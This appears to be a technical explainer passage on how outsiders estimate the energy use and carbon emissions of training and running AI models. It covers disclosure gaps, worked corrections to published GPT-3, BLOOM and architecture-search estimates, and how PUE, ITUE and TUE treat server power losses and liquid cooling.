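Most of the largest AI companies do not publish the inputs needed for this estimate. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual assessment by academic researchers, scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had also changed the criteria and added companies. Training computation, which an outsider needs to work out the processor-hours, was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), ten of the 13 gave no key information on environmental impact, including energy, carbon and water. The ten include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, although Google had published every input for T5 four years earlier.

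Company-wide figures can't replace the missing data for OpenAI and Anthropic, two specialist AI firms. In August 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Face Climate Questions Ahead of Potential IPOs*, a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, reported that neither company had disclosed its greenhouse gas emissions.

Meta published part of what the formula needs for Llama 4. Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a catalogue page for one of the models, lists 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100s, a power of 700 W per GPU and the 1,999 tons of location-based emissions, but no separate PUE or carbon intensity. Multiplying the hours by the power gives 5,166 MWh, or 0.387 kg of emissions per kWh. An outsider can't tell whether this reflects, for example, a PUE of 1.10 and a carbon intensity of 0.352 kg/kWh, or a PUE of 1.20 and a carbon intensity of 0.32 kg/kWh. The page describes the power as "adjusted for power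 usage efficiency", but 700 W is the H100's thermal design power (TDP), so it is unclear where PUE entered the calculation, if it did.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is a much better example. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) publish enough data for anyone to repeat the calculation. They measured each GPU's power several times a second, then multiplied GPU power by 1.74, an estimate from the research group Epoch AI, to cover the rest of the server and other IT equipment. The data-centre company and its electricity supplier provided the PUE of 1.2 and the carbon intensity of 0.332 kgCO2e per kWh. The final training runs used 1.49 million GPU-hours and 1,947 MWh, and emitted 647 tCO2e. These figures imply that the GPUs averaged about 630 W each, or roughly 1,090 W with the rest of the IT equipment included, which makes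 Meta's 700 W for the same type of GPU look low.

Morrison and colleagues also counted emissions from outside the final runs. Experiments, failed runs and other development work emitted 2,757 tons, generating artificial training data emitted 675, and making the hardware accounted for 172. Including the final runs, the total was 4,251 tons. The formula usually covers just the final runs, which account for only 15% of that. Olmo 3's largest model has 32 billion parameters, so these totals are a poor guide to the footprint of the biggest commercial models, but they do show that a developer can keep such accounts.

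Smaller developers sometimes publish the inputs too. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) covers a set of Finnish language models trained on LUMI, a hydropowered supercomputer. It lists the training times, 32 GPU modules at 560 W each, a PUE of 1.04 and a carbon intensity of 0.004. The 560 W figure is the modules' theoretical maximum, not a measurement. At that carbon intensity, T5's 86 MWh would have caused about a third of a ton of emissions.

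### Estimating with missing inputs

Outsiders can do little to check a model's footprint unless all the inputs are public. *Made in Hungary* (2026) applied the formula to several Hungarian language models. For one, Racka, it estimated 1,245 kg of CO2 equivalent, within 3.5% of the 1,290 kg that Racka's developers had reported. For a model from the bank OTP, the developers had disclosed that training took 96 specialised processors four months, or roughly 280,000 processor-hours. The footprint could not be estimated because neither they nor, apparently, the processor's manufacturer had published its power consumption.

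The data needed for these estimates is often missing. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) drew on Epoch AI's dataset of AI models and found GPU-hours directly available for only 131 of them, or 15%. It estimated the hours for 103 more from other details. For GPT-4, it assumed a PUE of 1.2 because the model dated from after 2018, and the average US electricity mix because the developers were in the United States. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates emissions for models on the sharing site Hugging Face, replaces measured power with the chip's TDP multiplied by an assumed utilisation factor, meant to reflect how hard the chip worked.

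Some software calculators use a default PUE when the user doesn't provide one. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025) compares tools whose defaults range from 1.0 to 1.67, as well as several that omit PUE. For T5's 76 MWh of IT energy, the estimated total would be 76 MWh with the lowest default and 127 MWh with the highest.

Newer estimates can also rely on old inputs. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates emissions with a PUE of 1.1 and a carbon intensity of 0.429, the latter taken directly from Patterson and colleagues. The PUE is plausible for a large cloud company's data centre today, but the carbon intensity is the US grid average for 2020, which Patterson and colleagues used for GPT-3 only because they had no figure for the site.

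## How much of the error in such estimates comes from PUE?

PUE accounts for only a small part of the error in the best-known estimates. Wrong assumptions about how fast the chips ran, how the developers used them and which grid supplied them account for far more. GPT-3 is a useful test case because two teams estimated its training energy separately, and their results differ by a factor of almost seven.

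### Two estimates for GPT-3

In *Carbontracker*, Anthony, Kanding and Selvan (2020) introduced a free program that tracks the energy a computer uses while it trains a model. In an appendix, they also estimated GPT-3's training energy by calculation. They started from 3.14 × 10²³ operations, the same total Patterson and colleagues used a year later, but had to assume almost everything else.

They assumed that OpenAI had used the most powerful version of the V100 GPU, running at its advertised peak speed and drawing its rated maximum power. They used the average PUE for Microsoft's new data centres in 2015. Patterson and colleagues had OpenAI's own measurements of speed, power and PUE.

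| Input | 2020 estimate | 2021 estimate | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip (trillion operations per second) | 130 | 24.6 | × 5.28 |
| Power per chip | 250 W | 330 W | × 1.32 |
| PUE | 1.125 | 1.10 | × 0.98 |
| Total energy | 189 MWh | 1,287 MWh | × 6.8 |

Chip speed explains most of the gap. A chip running at a fifth of its peak speed takes five times as long to do the same work and draws power the whole time. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend much of a training run waiting for data from memory or other chips. Like the V100s, Google's TPU v3 chips ran well below their peak, reaching only 28% to 39% of it on the four large models that Patterson and colleagues measured.

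Using the correct PUE of 1.10 would have lowered the 2020 estimate to 185 MWh, slightly further from the later figure of 1,287 MWh. To reach that figure with their other inputs unchanged, Anthony and colleagues would have needed a PUE of about 7.7, far higher than any real data centre's.

The earlier estimate was presented as an upper limit, with training said to emit "up to" 85 tons of CO2 equivalent. The later estimate was 552 tons. Using a chip's rated maximum power tends to raise an estimate, but here the assumption of peak speed lowered it by more. The real gap may be even wider, because OpenAI's 330 W figure may leave out part of the server.

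Once someone has measured a type of chip in a whole server, its power is easier to estimate accurately than its speed. Patterson and colleagues found that average power varied little between AI models, with a standard deviation of 2% for the V100 and about 10% for the TPU v3. An outsider who uses such an average will probably make an error no larger than a typical error in PUE.

### An estimate that was 88 times too high

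A more famous mistake appeared in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), a paper that helped draw researchers' attention to AI's energy use. It estimated the footprint of several language models and of the "neural architecture search" that Google had used to find the Evolved Transformer. In this kind of search, a program trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one.

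Strubell and colleagues estimated that the search would take 274,120 hours on a machine that had eight P100 GPUs and drew 1,515 W. They multiplied the energy by a PUE of 1.58, the global average in 2018, and got 656 MWh. At the US average carbon intensity, this came to 626,155 pounds of CO2 equivalent, or 284 metric tons. They compared this to the lifetime emissions of about five cars, including fuel.

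Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, put its actual emissions at 3.2 tons. Four corrections make up the difference:

| Correction | Emissions fall by a factor of | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Small test models instead of full-size ones | 18.7 | 65% |
| Google's TPU v2 chips instead of P100 GPUs | 3.3 | 27% |
| PUE of 1.10 instead of 1.58 | 1.4 | 8% |
| Local grid instead of the US average | 1.0 | 0% |
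| All four | 88 | 100% |

(The shares are logarithmic, because the factors multiply instead of adding. By the same measure, chip speed made up 87% of the gap between the two GPT-3 estimates.)

The largest correction is to the amount of computation assumed for each training step in Google's search. The search took 979 million steps, and Strubell and colleagues assumed that each one trained a full-size model on eight GPUs. Google had used a smaller model and an eighth as much data per step to save time and money. Each step could have run on one GPU and would have taken less than half as long, which lowers the estimate by factors of 8 and 2.3 respectively. Patterson and colleagues concede that the original paper scattered these details over several subsections.

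Correcting only the PUE would have lowered Strubell and colleagues' estimate from 284 tons to 198, while correcting only their misunderstanding of the search procedure would have lowered it to about 15.

Their PUE may not have been a mistake. They were estimating what the search would emit on ordinary GPUs in an average data centre, and 1.58 was a reasonable value for that. The correct figure for that setup was about 15 tons, so their estimate was off by a factor of 18.7. The remaining factor of almost five comes from comparing their figure with the search's actual emissions at Google, which they were not trying to estimate.

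Their power figure may also have been too low. Software readings gave 189 W per P100, whereas Patterson and colleagues measured 296 W on a similar task when they included fans, power supplies and the network switch. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differed, but it suggests that an estimate of Google's energy use based on these two inputs would have had too high a PUE and too low a server power, and that these errors would have largely cancelled out.

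Some press reports then added a much bigger error by presenting the emissions from the search as those from training one model. Developers run such a search once for a type of problem and can reuse the resulting design many times. Strubell and colleagues estimated the emissions from training the larger ordinary Transformer once at 192 pounds, less than a three-thousandth of their figure for the search.

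### How far can a wrong PUE move the result?

In both cases the other errors were large enough to hide the effect of PUE. To show that effect alone, the table assumes that GPT-3's figure of 1,170 MWh for IT equipment energy is correct and varies only the PUE and the carbon intensity. The PUE values are the real one of 1.10, the Uptime Institute's 2026 per-facility average of 1.52, and the 2020 US average of 1.59. The middle carbon intensity comes from the original estimate, and the highest is five times the lowest.

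| PUE | Total energy | Emissions at 0.10 kg/kWh | At 0.429 kg/kWh | At 0.50 kg/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1,287 MWh | 129 t | 552 t | 644 t |
| 1.52 | 1,778 MWh | 178 t | 763 t | 889 t |
| 1.59 | 1,860 MWh | 186 t | 798 t | 930 t |

Using the national average PUE for an efficient cloud data centre would raise the estimate by 45%, a bigger error than the wrong chip power caused in the 2020 estimate. If a developer publishes its processor-hours and measured server power but not its PUE, a bad guess at PUE could easily be the largest error in the energy figure.

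The grid's carbon intensity still affects emissions more than PUE does. GPT-3 would emit 186 tons in the least efficient of these buildings on the cleaner grid, but 644 tons in the most efficient one on the dirtier grid.

A fivefold range in carbon intensity is realistic. Patterson and colleagues found differences of about five to ten times between sites in the same country owned by the same company. *Primer* (2021), a paper on a more efficient language model, lists Google data centres with PUEs of 1.08 to 1.12 but carbon intensities of 0.055 to 0.545 kg/kWh. These are net intensities, so part of that tenfold range reflects the clean energy that Google bought.

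The range can be wider between countries. Anthony and colleagues calculated that training the same small medical-imaging model would emit 61 times as much in Estonia as in Sweden, using average carbon intensities for 2016. They also found that training a model in Denmark during the cleanest hours of the day could emit a quarter as much as training it during peak hours, based on the week they studied.

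Wrong assumptions about the grid can cause large errors in outsiders' estimates of emissions. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* estimated that training BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, emitted 220 tons, against published figures of 50 to 80 tons. It attributed the difference to its assumptions about the location and electricity mix. BLOOM was trained in France, where most electricity is nuclear. The same study's estimate for GPT-4, 15,000 tons, is close to a reference value of 12,000 to 15,000 tons, but that reference is also an estimate, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

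The grid can even reverse a comparison between models. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first Llama models, gives emissions of 27 tons for BLOOM and 82 for OPT, an earlier Meta model of similar size, each on its own grid. For a fair comparison, it then applies the US average of 0.385 kg/kWh to every model, which puts BLOOM at about 182 tons and OPT at about 137. BLOOM used more electricity, but the grid it trained on had lower emissions per kWh.

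Automatic calculators combine all these uncertainties. Patterson and colleagues compared two of them with their own results for the same processors and programs. One calculator's estimates ranged from 0.53 to 1.64 times the team's figures, and the other's ranged from 0.91 to 2.42 times.

### Counting the overhead twice

A correct PUE can still cause an error if someone applies it twice. Readers can easily do this with the table that Rottenberg and colleagues reprinted in 2026, because its 1,287 MWh figure for GPT-3 already includes PUE. The table first appeared in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023), so readers could have been making this mistake for years.

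BLOOM's entry in the energy column, 433 MWh, is exactly its 1,082,990 GPU-hours multiplied by each GPU's 400 W rating, with no PUE applied. GPT-3's computing equipment used 2.7 times as much energy as BLOOM's. The ratio for the whole facilities is 2.5, because BLOOM's data centre had a higher PUE, 1.2. Dividing GPT-3's entry by BLOOM's gives 3.0, which is too high. The emissions entries for the two models are consistent.

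The table lists OPT at 70 tons before PUE and 76 after, but 324 MWh at 0.231 kg/kWh would produce 75 tons before PUE. OPT's developers had told Luccioni and colleagues that they had not included PUE. Multiplying 75 tons by the listed PUE of 1.09 gives 82 tons, the same figure as in *LLaMA*.

Applying PUE twice multiplies the result by an extra factor of PUE, so the error is 10% for GPT-3 and would be 58% for the 2019 estimate of the architecture search. Strubell and colleagues made that mistake unlikely by heading their energy column "kWh·PUE", which is the simplest protection. Without such a label, a reader can multiply the published processor-hours by the power per processor and check whether the published energy figure equals that product or the product times PUE.

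### What BLOOM's power measurements added

BLOOM trained for 118 days on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. Multiplying GPU energy by the grid's carbon intensity of 0.057 kg/kWh gives 24.7 tons of emissions, or about 30 with the PUE of 1.2. Luccioni and colleagues estimated 50.5 tons because they also counted idle consumption and embodied carbon, the emissions from making the equipment.

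To find the idle consumption, they measured the power of the part of the machine that trained BLOOM in three states:

| State of the machine | Additional power | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Servers off; network, storage and cooling on | 27 kW | 13.5% |
| Servers on but doing nothing | 64 kW | 32% |
| Servers training BLOOM | 109 kW | 54.5% |

Nearly half the power would therefore have been used even without training. Luccioni and colleagues attribute 257 MWh and 14.6 tons to the first two states together. They chose this method over PUE because they think PUE misses some of a data centre's idle consumption.

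That criticism needs qualifying, because IT equipment energy includes the electricity that an idle server draws. The calculation left out that electricity one step earlier, by using the GPUs' rated power as the power of the whole computing system.

The 50.5-ton estimate is probably somewhat too high. The study's two energy figures add up to 690 MWh, but drawing 200 kW for 118 days uses about 568 MWh. A likely reason for the gap is that a GPU's rated power already includes its idle draw, so adding the measured idle power counts some of it twice. With 568 MWh, the total including embodied carbon would be about 44 tons.

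Multiplying GPU energy, based on the GPUs' rated maximum power, by the PUE of 1.2 gives 520 MWh, only 8% below the 568 MWh that the measurements imply. The estimate is close because the rated maximum overstated the GPUs' real power, which roughly made up for leaving out the other server parts, but nobody could have known this without the measurements.

Luccioni and colleagues estimated BLOOM's embodied carbon at 11.2 tons, assuming 2,500 kg for making each server and 150 kg for each GPU, spread over six years of use. They had no data from Nvidia on its GPUs, so they used a lower-bound estimate, and they left out the cooling and network equipment. Embodied carbon makes up 22% of BLOOM's footprint partly because French electricity is low-carbon. At the average US carbon intensity that Patterson's team used for GPT-3, the 11.2 tons would be under 4% of the total.

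"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" also counts the other experiments in the project that produced the model. The final training run caused only 37% of the project's emissions from GPU electricity. Counting only that run understates those emissions by a factor of 2.7, far more than ignoring a PUE of 1.2 would.

### Google's figure for a single prompt

Estimates of the energy used to answer queries vary even more than those for training. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) list estimates from about 0.3 to nearly 7 watt-hours (Wh, a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour) for a chatbot prompt. They work at Google, so they could measure the machines that run Gemini, the company's AI assistant.

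They recorded power at the machines' power supplies, including machines that Google keeps idle in reserve, and multiplied the total by the PUE of each campus. Then they divided by the number of prompts. In May 2025 the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh:

| Component | Energy per prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators at work | 0.14 Wh | 58% |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 Wh | 25% |
| Idle machines | 0.02 Wh | 10% |
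| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 Wh | 8% |

For comparison, the paper also gives an estimate made the way many earlier studies had done it, counting only the accelerators and using only the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. The result was 0.10 Wh, lower than the full figure by a factor of 2.4. Picking the best data centres and leaving out the host machines each lowered the estimate by a factor of about 1.4. Leaving out idle machines and leaving out PUE each lowered it by a factor of about 1.1. Multiplying the narrow figure by a PUE of 1.09 would give 0.11 Wh, still less than half the full figure.

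Only Google can check these measurements. To get the median of 0.24 Wh, Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind Gemini, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. A long answer from a heavier model can use far more, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would not give Gemini's total energy use. The figure also excludes training, users' devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

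Estimates of energy per prompt also go out of date quickly. The energy per median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year, mostly because of more efficient models, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. An analyst who applied the 2024 figure to 2025 would overestimate the energy by that same factor, a much larger error than any PUE could cause.

The emissions per prompt depend heavily on the accounting method. Elsworth and colleagues report 0.03 grams, of which 0.023 grams come from electricity. They use a market-based intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour, which credits Google's clean-energy purchases. The location-based intensity for the same year was 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would raise the emissions from electricity to 0.083 grams, 3.7 times as much. By comparison, the overhead that PUE measures adds 9%.

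Benchmarks disagree for reasons other than PUE. Two measurement projects got results for energy per query that differed sixfold for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Differences in batching, in which a chip processes several users' prompts together, can cause such gaps. When Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on a rented cloud server without batching, it used about 4 Wh per request, and roughly three-quarters of the energy went to keeping the model loaded and ready.

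### Per-query figures in 2026

The 2025 figures were still in use in late 2026. In October, *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) based the energy of an ordinary chatbot answer on Google's 0.24 Wh, Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 0.34 Wh for ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the last figure in a June 2025 blog post, without a method. If it leaves out the building's overhead, a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 would raise it to between 0.37 and 0.41 Wh. If it also leaves out host and idle machines, the true figure could be much higher. In November, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) criticised the water figure in Google's study, which excludes the water that power plants use.

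Outside estimates are becoming more systematic. In September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group launched CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of models whose developers publish no energy data. It runs open models on known hardware, then infers each closed model's energy per token (a word or piece of a word) from the open models that perform most like it. The estimates are based on more than 2,400 test runs, but matching by performance can't show what hardware a company uses or how much of that hardware's capacity is in use.

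Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* covers host servers, idle capacity, overhead and embodied emissions as well as accelerators. By default it uses a PUE of 1.45 and a carbon intensity of 640 grams per kilowatt-hour, which represents a data centre with its own gas-fired power plant. Users can change both.

Google's median prompt used about 0.22 Wh before overhead. With CLEER's default PUE and carbon intensity, the prompt's electricity would cause about 0.20 grams of emissions, nine times as much as under Google's market-based accounting. The higher PUE accounts for a factor of 1.3 and the higher carbon intensity for a factor of 6.8.

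## What energy losses inside the server does PUE count as useful?

PUE counts all the electricity that enters a server as IT energy, including what the power supply, voltage regulators and fans use or lose as heat without doing any computing. In a current AI rack, power conversion alone loses about a tenth of the electricity. At the 10 MW site with a PUE of 1.10, that would be roughly 1 MW, as much as all the overhead that PUE measures.

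### From the socket to the chip

The processors in an AI server run on less than 1 volt, but the rack typically receives alternating current at 400 to 480 volts. *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers* (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026) describes the steps in between. A power supply in the rack converts the alternating current to direct current at about 400 volts, then lowers it to around 48 to 54 volts. Voltage regulators on the server's circuit board lower it again, usually first to 12 volts and then to the 0.6 to 0.8 volts that a modern processor needs.

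Such a low voltage requires a very large current. A processor that uses 1,400 W at 0.7 volts draws 2,000 amperes, which Zahner and colleagues expect chips to reach by 2028. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so at 2,000 amperes a resistance of ten millionths of an ohm between the regulator and the chip would waste 40 W. Regulators are usually beside the processor, so the current has to cross the board. Engineers are working on mounting them directly under the processor to shorten the path.

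Joshi, Alenezi and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency*, calculated the losses for a rack supply that delivers 5,000 W to the chips:

| Step | Power in | Power lost | Share of rack input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 V alternating to 400 V direct current | 5,534 W | 83 W | 1.5% |
| 400 V to 51 V | 5,451 W | 109 W | 2.0% |
| About 50 V to 1 V, next to the chip | 5,342 W | 342 W | 6.2% |
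| All three | 5,534 W | 534 W | 9.6% |

Almost two-thirds of the loss occurs in the last step.

AI workloads make these losses worse because the chips' power draw swings as they alternate between calculating and exchanging data, and converters are less efficient at low load. When the chips need only 510 W, the same supply is about 82% efficient instead of 90%. Joshi and colleagues modelled a load that switches between 5,000 W and 510 W every half second. Efficiency over the whole cycle was 89.45%, compared with 90.96% for a steady load with the same average, so the swings increased the rack's electricity use by about 1.7%.

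These figures are estimates, not measurements from a working rack. The efficiency curves come from manufacturers' data sheets, the load is a simplified square wave, and the calculation leaves out the fans.

### How much do the fans use?

Fan power is harder to quantify. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI data-centre power systems, says that a server's fans and network cards use a "non-negligible share" of its power, but gives no figure.

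The best measurements come from *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025), which compared two servers with eight H100 GPUs each. One was air-cooled by eight fans. The other had liquid-cooled plates on its GPUs and CPU and needed four fans for the remaining parts. While training five language models further on new data, the air-cooled server drew 6.3 kW on average and the liquid-cooled one drew 5.2 kW.

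The GPUs accounted for only about 0.16 kW of the difference. The rest of the machine accounted for the other 1.0 kW, about 16% of the air-cooled server's power. Fans are the most likely explanation, particularly since the gap between the servers grew from 0.4 kW when idle to 1.2 kW in a stress test. But Latif and colleagues didn't meter the fans separately, and the servers had different CPUs, so 16% is only a rough estimate of the fans' share.

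Cooling also affected the GPUs' speed, because GPUs slow down when they get hot. In the stress test, the liquid-cooled GPUs stayed at 41–50°C and performed 17% more operations per second than the air-cooled ones, which reached 72°C. Combined with the lower power use, this meant about 37% more computation per kilowatt-hour. In the actual training runs, the speeds were nearly identical, so most of the benefit came from lower power use.

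### Why liquid cooling can make PUE worse

Suppose an air-cooled server draws 1,000 W. Its compute components (the processors, memory and other parts that do the computing) use 850 W, its fans use 100 W, and 50 W goes to conversion losses. The building adds 200 W of overhead. The operator then switches to liquid cooling, which removes the fans and adds 30 W of pumps outside the rack:

| | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
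|---|---|---|
| Compute components | 850 W | 850 W |
| Fans | 100 W | 0 W |
| Conversion losses | 50 W | 50 W |
| IT equipment power | 1,000 W | 900 W |
| Overhead | 200 W | 230 W |
| Total | 1,200 W | 1,130 W |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.26 |

The change saves 70 W, or almost 6% of the electricity, but PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.26. The fans counted as IT equipment, so removing them shrank the denominator, and the pumps that replaced them count as overhead. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems* uses a similar case to show that PUE comparisons aren't always fair.

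If the pumps were inside the rack, where ISO/IEC count them as IT equipment, the PUE would be 1.22 for the same total.

Liquid cooling doesn't always raise PUE. It often works with warmer water than air cooling does, so the chillers use less electricity, a saving the example leaves out. PUE would stay at 1.20 if the rest of the overhead fell from 200 W to 150 W, and would improve if it fell further. Either way, the change in PUE is a poor guide to how much electricity the operator saved.

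Power supplies cause the same problem. In 2025 Nvidia introduced a design that distributes direct current at 800 volts, partly because racks' power needs are outgrowing the present system. A 1 MW rack would need almost 21,000 amperes at 48 volts, compared with 1,250 at 800 volts. The new design converts alternating to direct current where power enters the data centre instead of inside each rack. Zahner and colleagues report that overall efficiency could rise by up to 5%.

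But the new design also moves a loss from the IT side to the facility side. Joshi and colleagues put the loss at that step at 1.5%, which would be 0.15 MW at the 10 MW site. If the loss moved outside the racks and nothing else changed, IT power would fall to 9.85 MW, the total would stay at 11 MW, and the PUE would rise from 1.10 to 1.12. The redesign would have to cut total power by about 1.5% to bring the PUE back to 1.10.

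### ITUE and TUE

One solution is to apply the idea of PUE a second time, inside the server. A working group on energy-efficient supercomputing proposed this in a paper by Patterson, Poole and colleagues (2013), *TUE, a new energy-efficiency metric applied at ORNL's Jaguar*. (Its lead author is Michael Patterson of Intel, not the Patterson whose team estimated GPT-3's footprint.) It defines two metrics, IT-power usage effectiveness (ITUE) and total-power usage effectiveness (TUE):

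ITUE = energy entering the IT equipment ÷ energy reaching its compute components

TUE = total facility energy ÷ energy reaching the compute components = PUE × ITUE

Like PUE, ITUE and TUE have a minimum of 1.0 and cover a full year. In the liquid-cooling example, ITUE falls from 1.18 (1,000 ÷ 850) to 1.06 (900 ÷ 850), and TUE falls from 1.41 (1,200 ÷ 850) to 1.33 (1,130 ÷ 850). TUE is the same whether the pumps are inside or outside the rack, because it counts them as support equipment either way. Since the compute components use 850 W in both cases, TUE falls by the same percentage as total power, just under 6%.

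Patterson, Poole and colleagues also show how PUE can discourage an operator from buying better servers. They compare two data centres with 10,000 servers each, in identical buildings with 1.98 MW of overhead. In both, the compute components use 198 W per server. The cheaper servers lose another 114 W in power supplies and regulators and use 18 W for fans, totalling 330 W. The better servers lose 56 W and use 12 W for fans, totalling 266 W.

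| | Cheaper servers | Better servers |
|---|---|---|
| IT equipment power | 3.30 MW | 2.66 MW |
| Total power | 5.28 MW | 4.64 MW |
| PUE | 1.60 | 1.74 |
| ITUE | 1.67 | 1.34 |
| TUE | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The data centre with the better servers uses 12% less electricity but has a worse PUE. The server figures come from an unpublished Intel model. The comparison also holds overhead fixed, though in practice it would probably shrink a little because the better servers give off less heat. Conversion losses have since fallen a great deal, from 35% of input in the cheaper servers to roughly 10% in the 2026 rack calculation.

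James Hamilton of Amazon Web Services had already proposed a very similar metric, tPUE, in *PUE and Total Power Usage Efficiency (tPUE)*. It divides total facility power by the power that reaches chips, disks and similar parts, and counts all fan power and power-conversion losses as infrastructure overhead. Hamilton was worried that PUE could get worse when a design saved energy by replacing many small server fans with a few large ones at the rack. Some suppliers of container-sized data centres were also counting the whole container, including much of its cooling, as IT equipment.

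The main difference from TUE is that Hamilton specified where to meter the total. An operator would measure it before the transformer that lowers the supply from about 13,000 volts, or add that transformer's losses if the meter came after it.

### Measuring Jaguar

Jaguar, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the test case for the new metrics. It had 200 cabinets, each with a large blower that pushed air upwards through the electronics. At the top, the hot air boiled a refrigerant, which carried the heat to 48 pumping units outside the cabinets.

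The laboratory could meter Jaguar's power at only two points, the switchboards that fed the whole machine and the output of the cabinets' power supplies. In *The Energy Efficiency of the Jaguar Supercomputer*, Hsu, Poole and Maxwell (2012) used averages for January 2011 and estimated the rest:

| Where the power went | Average power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Compute components | 3,536 kW | What remained after the regulators |
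| Voltage regulators | 674 kW | Assumed 84% efficiency |
| Power supplies | 366 kW | Assumed 92% efficiency |
| Blowers | 524 kW | Calculated from fan speeds |
| Refrigerant pumping units | 195 kW | What remained of the total |
| Total at the switchboards | 5,296 kW | Metered |

The 84% is the crucial assumption because it determines how much of the metered 4,210 kW leaving the power supplies is estimated to have reached the compute components. Manufacturers often treat such figures as trade secrets, so Hsu and colleagues based theirs on public data for two other supercomputers, Japan's K computer and Germany's JUGENE.

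Patterson, Poole and colleagues used the same method and got an ITUE of 1.49. They multiplied this by the building's PUE of 1.25 to get a TUE of 1.86. For every kilowatt-hour that reached the compute components, the machine's own power and cooling equipment took another 0.49, and the rest of the building took about 0.37. PUE counts only the building's share as overhead, so it leaves out the larger of the two losses.

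The result is not precise to two decimal places. Hsu and colleagues first used typical shares of cabinet power for blowers and conversion losses, which gave an ITUE of 1.57 and would make the TUE 1.96. They doubted this estimate because it implied that the refrigerant pumps used 400 kW, almost twice what their motors would draw at full load.

The final figure also combines one month's ITUE with a whole building's PUE, although both metrics are meant to cover a year. Multiplying them is valid only if both ratios count the same equipment as IT. The ITUE includes the refrigerant pumps in IT power. If the building's PUE counted them as overhead, the calculation counts them twice, and the true TUE was nearer 1.8.

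Hsu and colleagues estimated an ITUE of 1.36 for JUGENE, partly because it had one fewer conversion step. But that figure leaves out all of the machine's cooling except the fans, which makes JUGENE look more efficient in the comparison than it should.

### What studies of liquid cooling found

Around 2022, specialists from Nvidia and Vertiv, which makes data-centre cooling equipment, published *Power Usage Effectiveness Analysis of a High-Density Air-Liquid Hybrid Cooled Data Center* with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Vertiv's *Quantifying the Impact on PUE and Energy Consumption When Introducing Liquid Cooling* summarises the design. The team calculated the power use of a Baltimore data centre with 50 high-density racks in four cases, with liquid removing more of the heat each time. They also raised the water and air temperatures across the cases, so the savings don't come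 from the switch to liquid alone.

In a companion post, *Understanding the Limitations of PUE in Evaluating Liquid Cooling Efficiency*, Vertiv gives 1,692.5 kW as the power used for computing in the second and third cases. Using that figure for all four gives these results:

| Heat removed by liquid | Total power | Published PUE | TUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,563 kW | 1.38 | 1.51 |
| 61.4% | 2,403 kW | 1.35 | 1.42 |
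| 68.6% | 2,360 kW | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| 74.9% | 2,301 kW | 1.34 | 1.36 |

From the first case to the last, total power fell by 10.2%, but PUE fell by only about 3%. IT power fell by 7%, because the server fans used 80% less power, and overhead fell by 18%. PUE improved only because overhead fell by a larger percentage than IT power. Between the second and third cases, the data centre saved 43 kW and its PUE didn't change.

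Vertiv also says that TUE improved by 15.5%, which doesn't fit its own power figures. If computing power is constant, TUE must fall by the same percentage as total power, which fell by 10.2%. Vertiv's version of TUE subtracts only fan power from IT power, so losses in power supplies and regulators still count as IT power. Its TUE of 1.51 therefore isn't comparable with Jaguar's 1.86.

Heydari (2021) reports larger changes in the Nvidia slides *High Heat Density Single- and Two-Phase Cooling of Data Centers*, where moving from air cooling to a mix of air and liquid lowers PUE from 1.18 to 1.14 and TUE from 1.45 to 1.19. That would be an 18% cut in total power, but PUE would fall by only about 3%. The slides don't give the power figures behind these ratios.

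Both of those analyses come from companies that sell the equipment. An academic simulation from October 2026 found a larger saving still. Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, added liquid-cooled servers to EnergyPlus, a widely used program for simulating buildings. They then modelled a year at a data centre in Tampa, Florida, with 71 racks and a peak computing load of 2.1 MW. Liquid removed 80% of the heat and air the rest. In the most efficient design, water at 45°C cooled the chips and then gave up its heat to the outdoor air, without a chiller:

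| | Air-cooled | Warm-water cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Total facility energy | 23,633 MWh | 14,668 MWh |
| Energy for cooling plant | 6,100 MWh | 2,132 MWh |
| PUE | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| TUE, from the published ratios | 2.00 | 1.25 |

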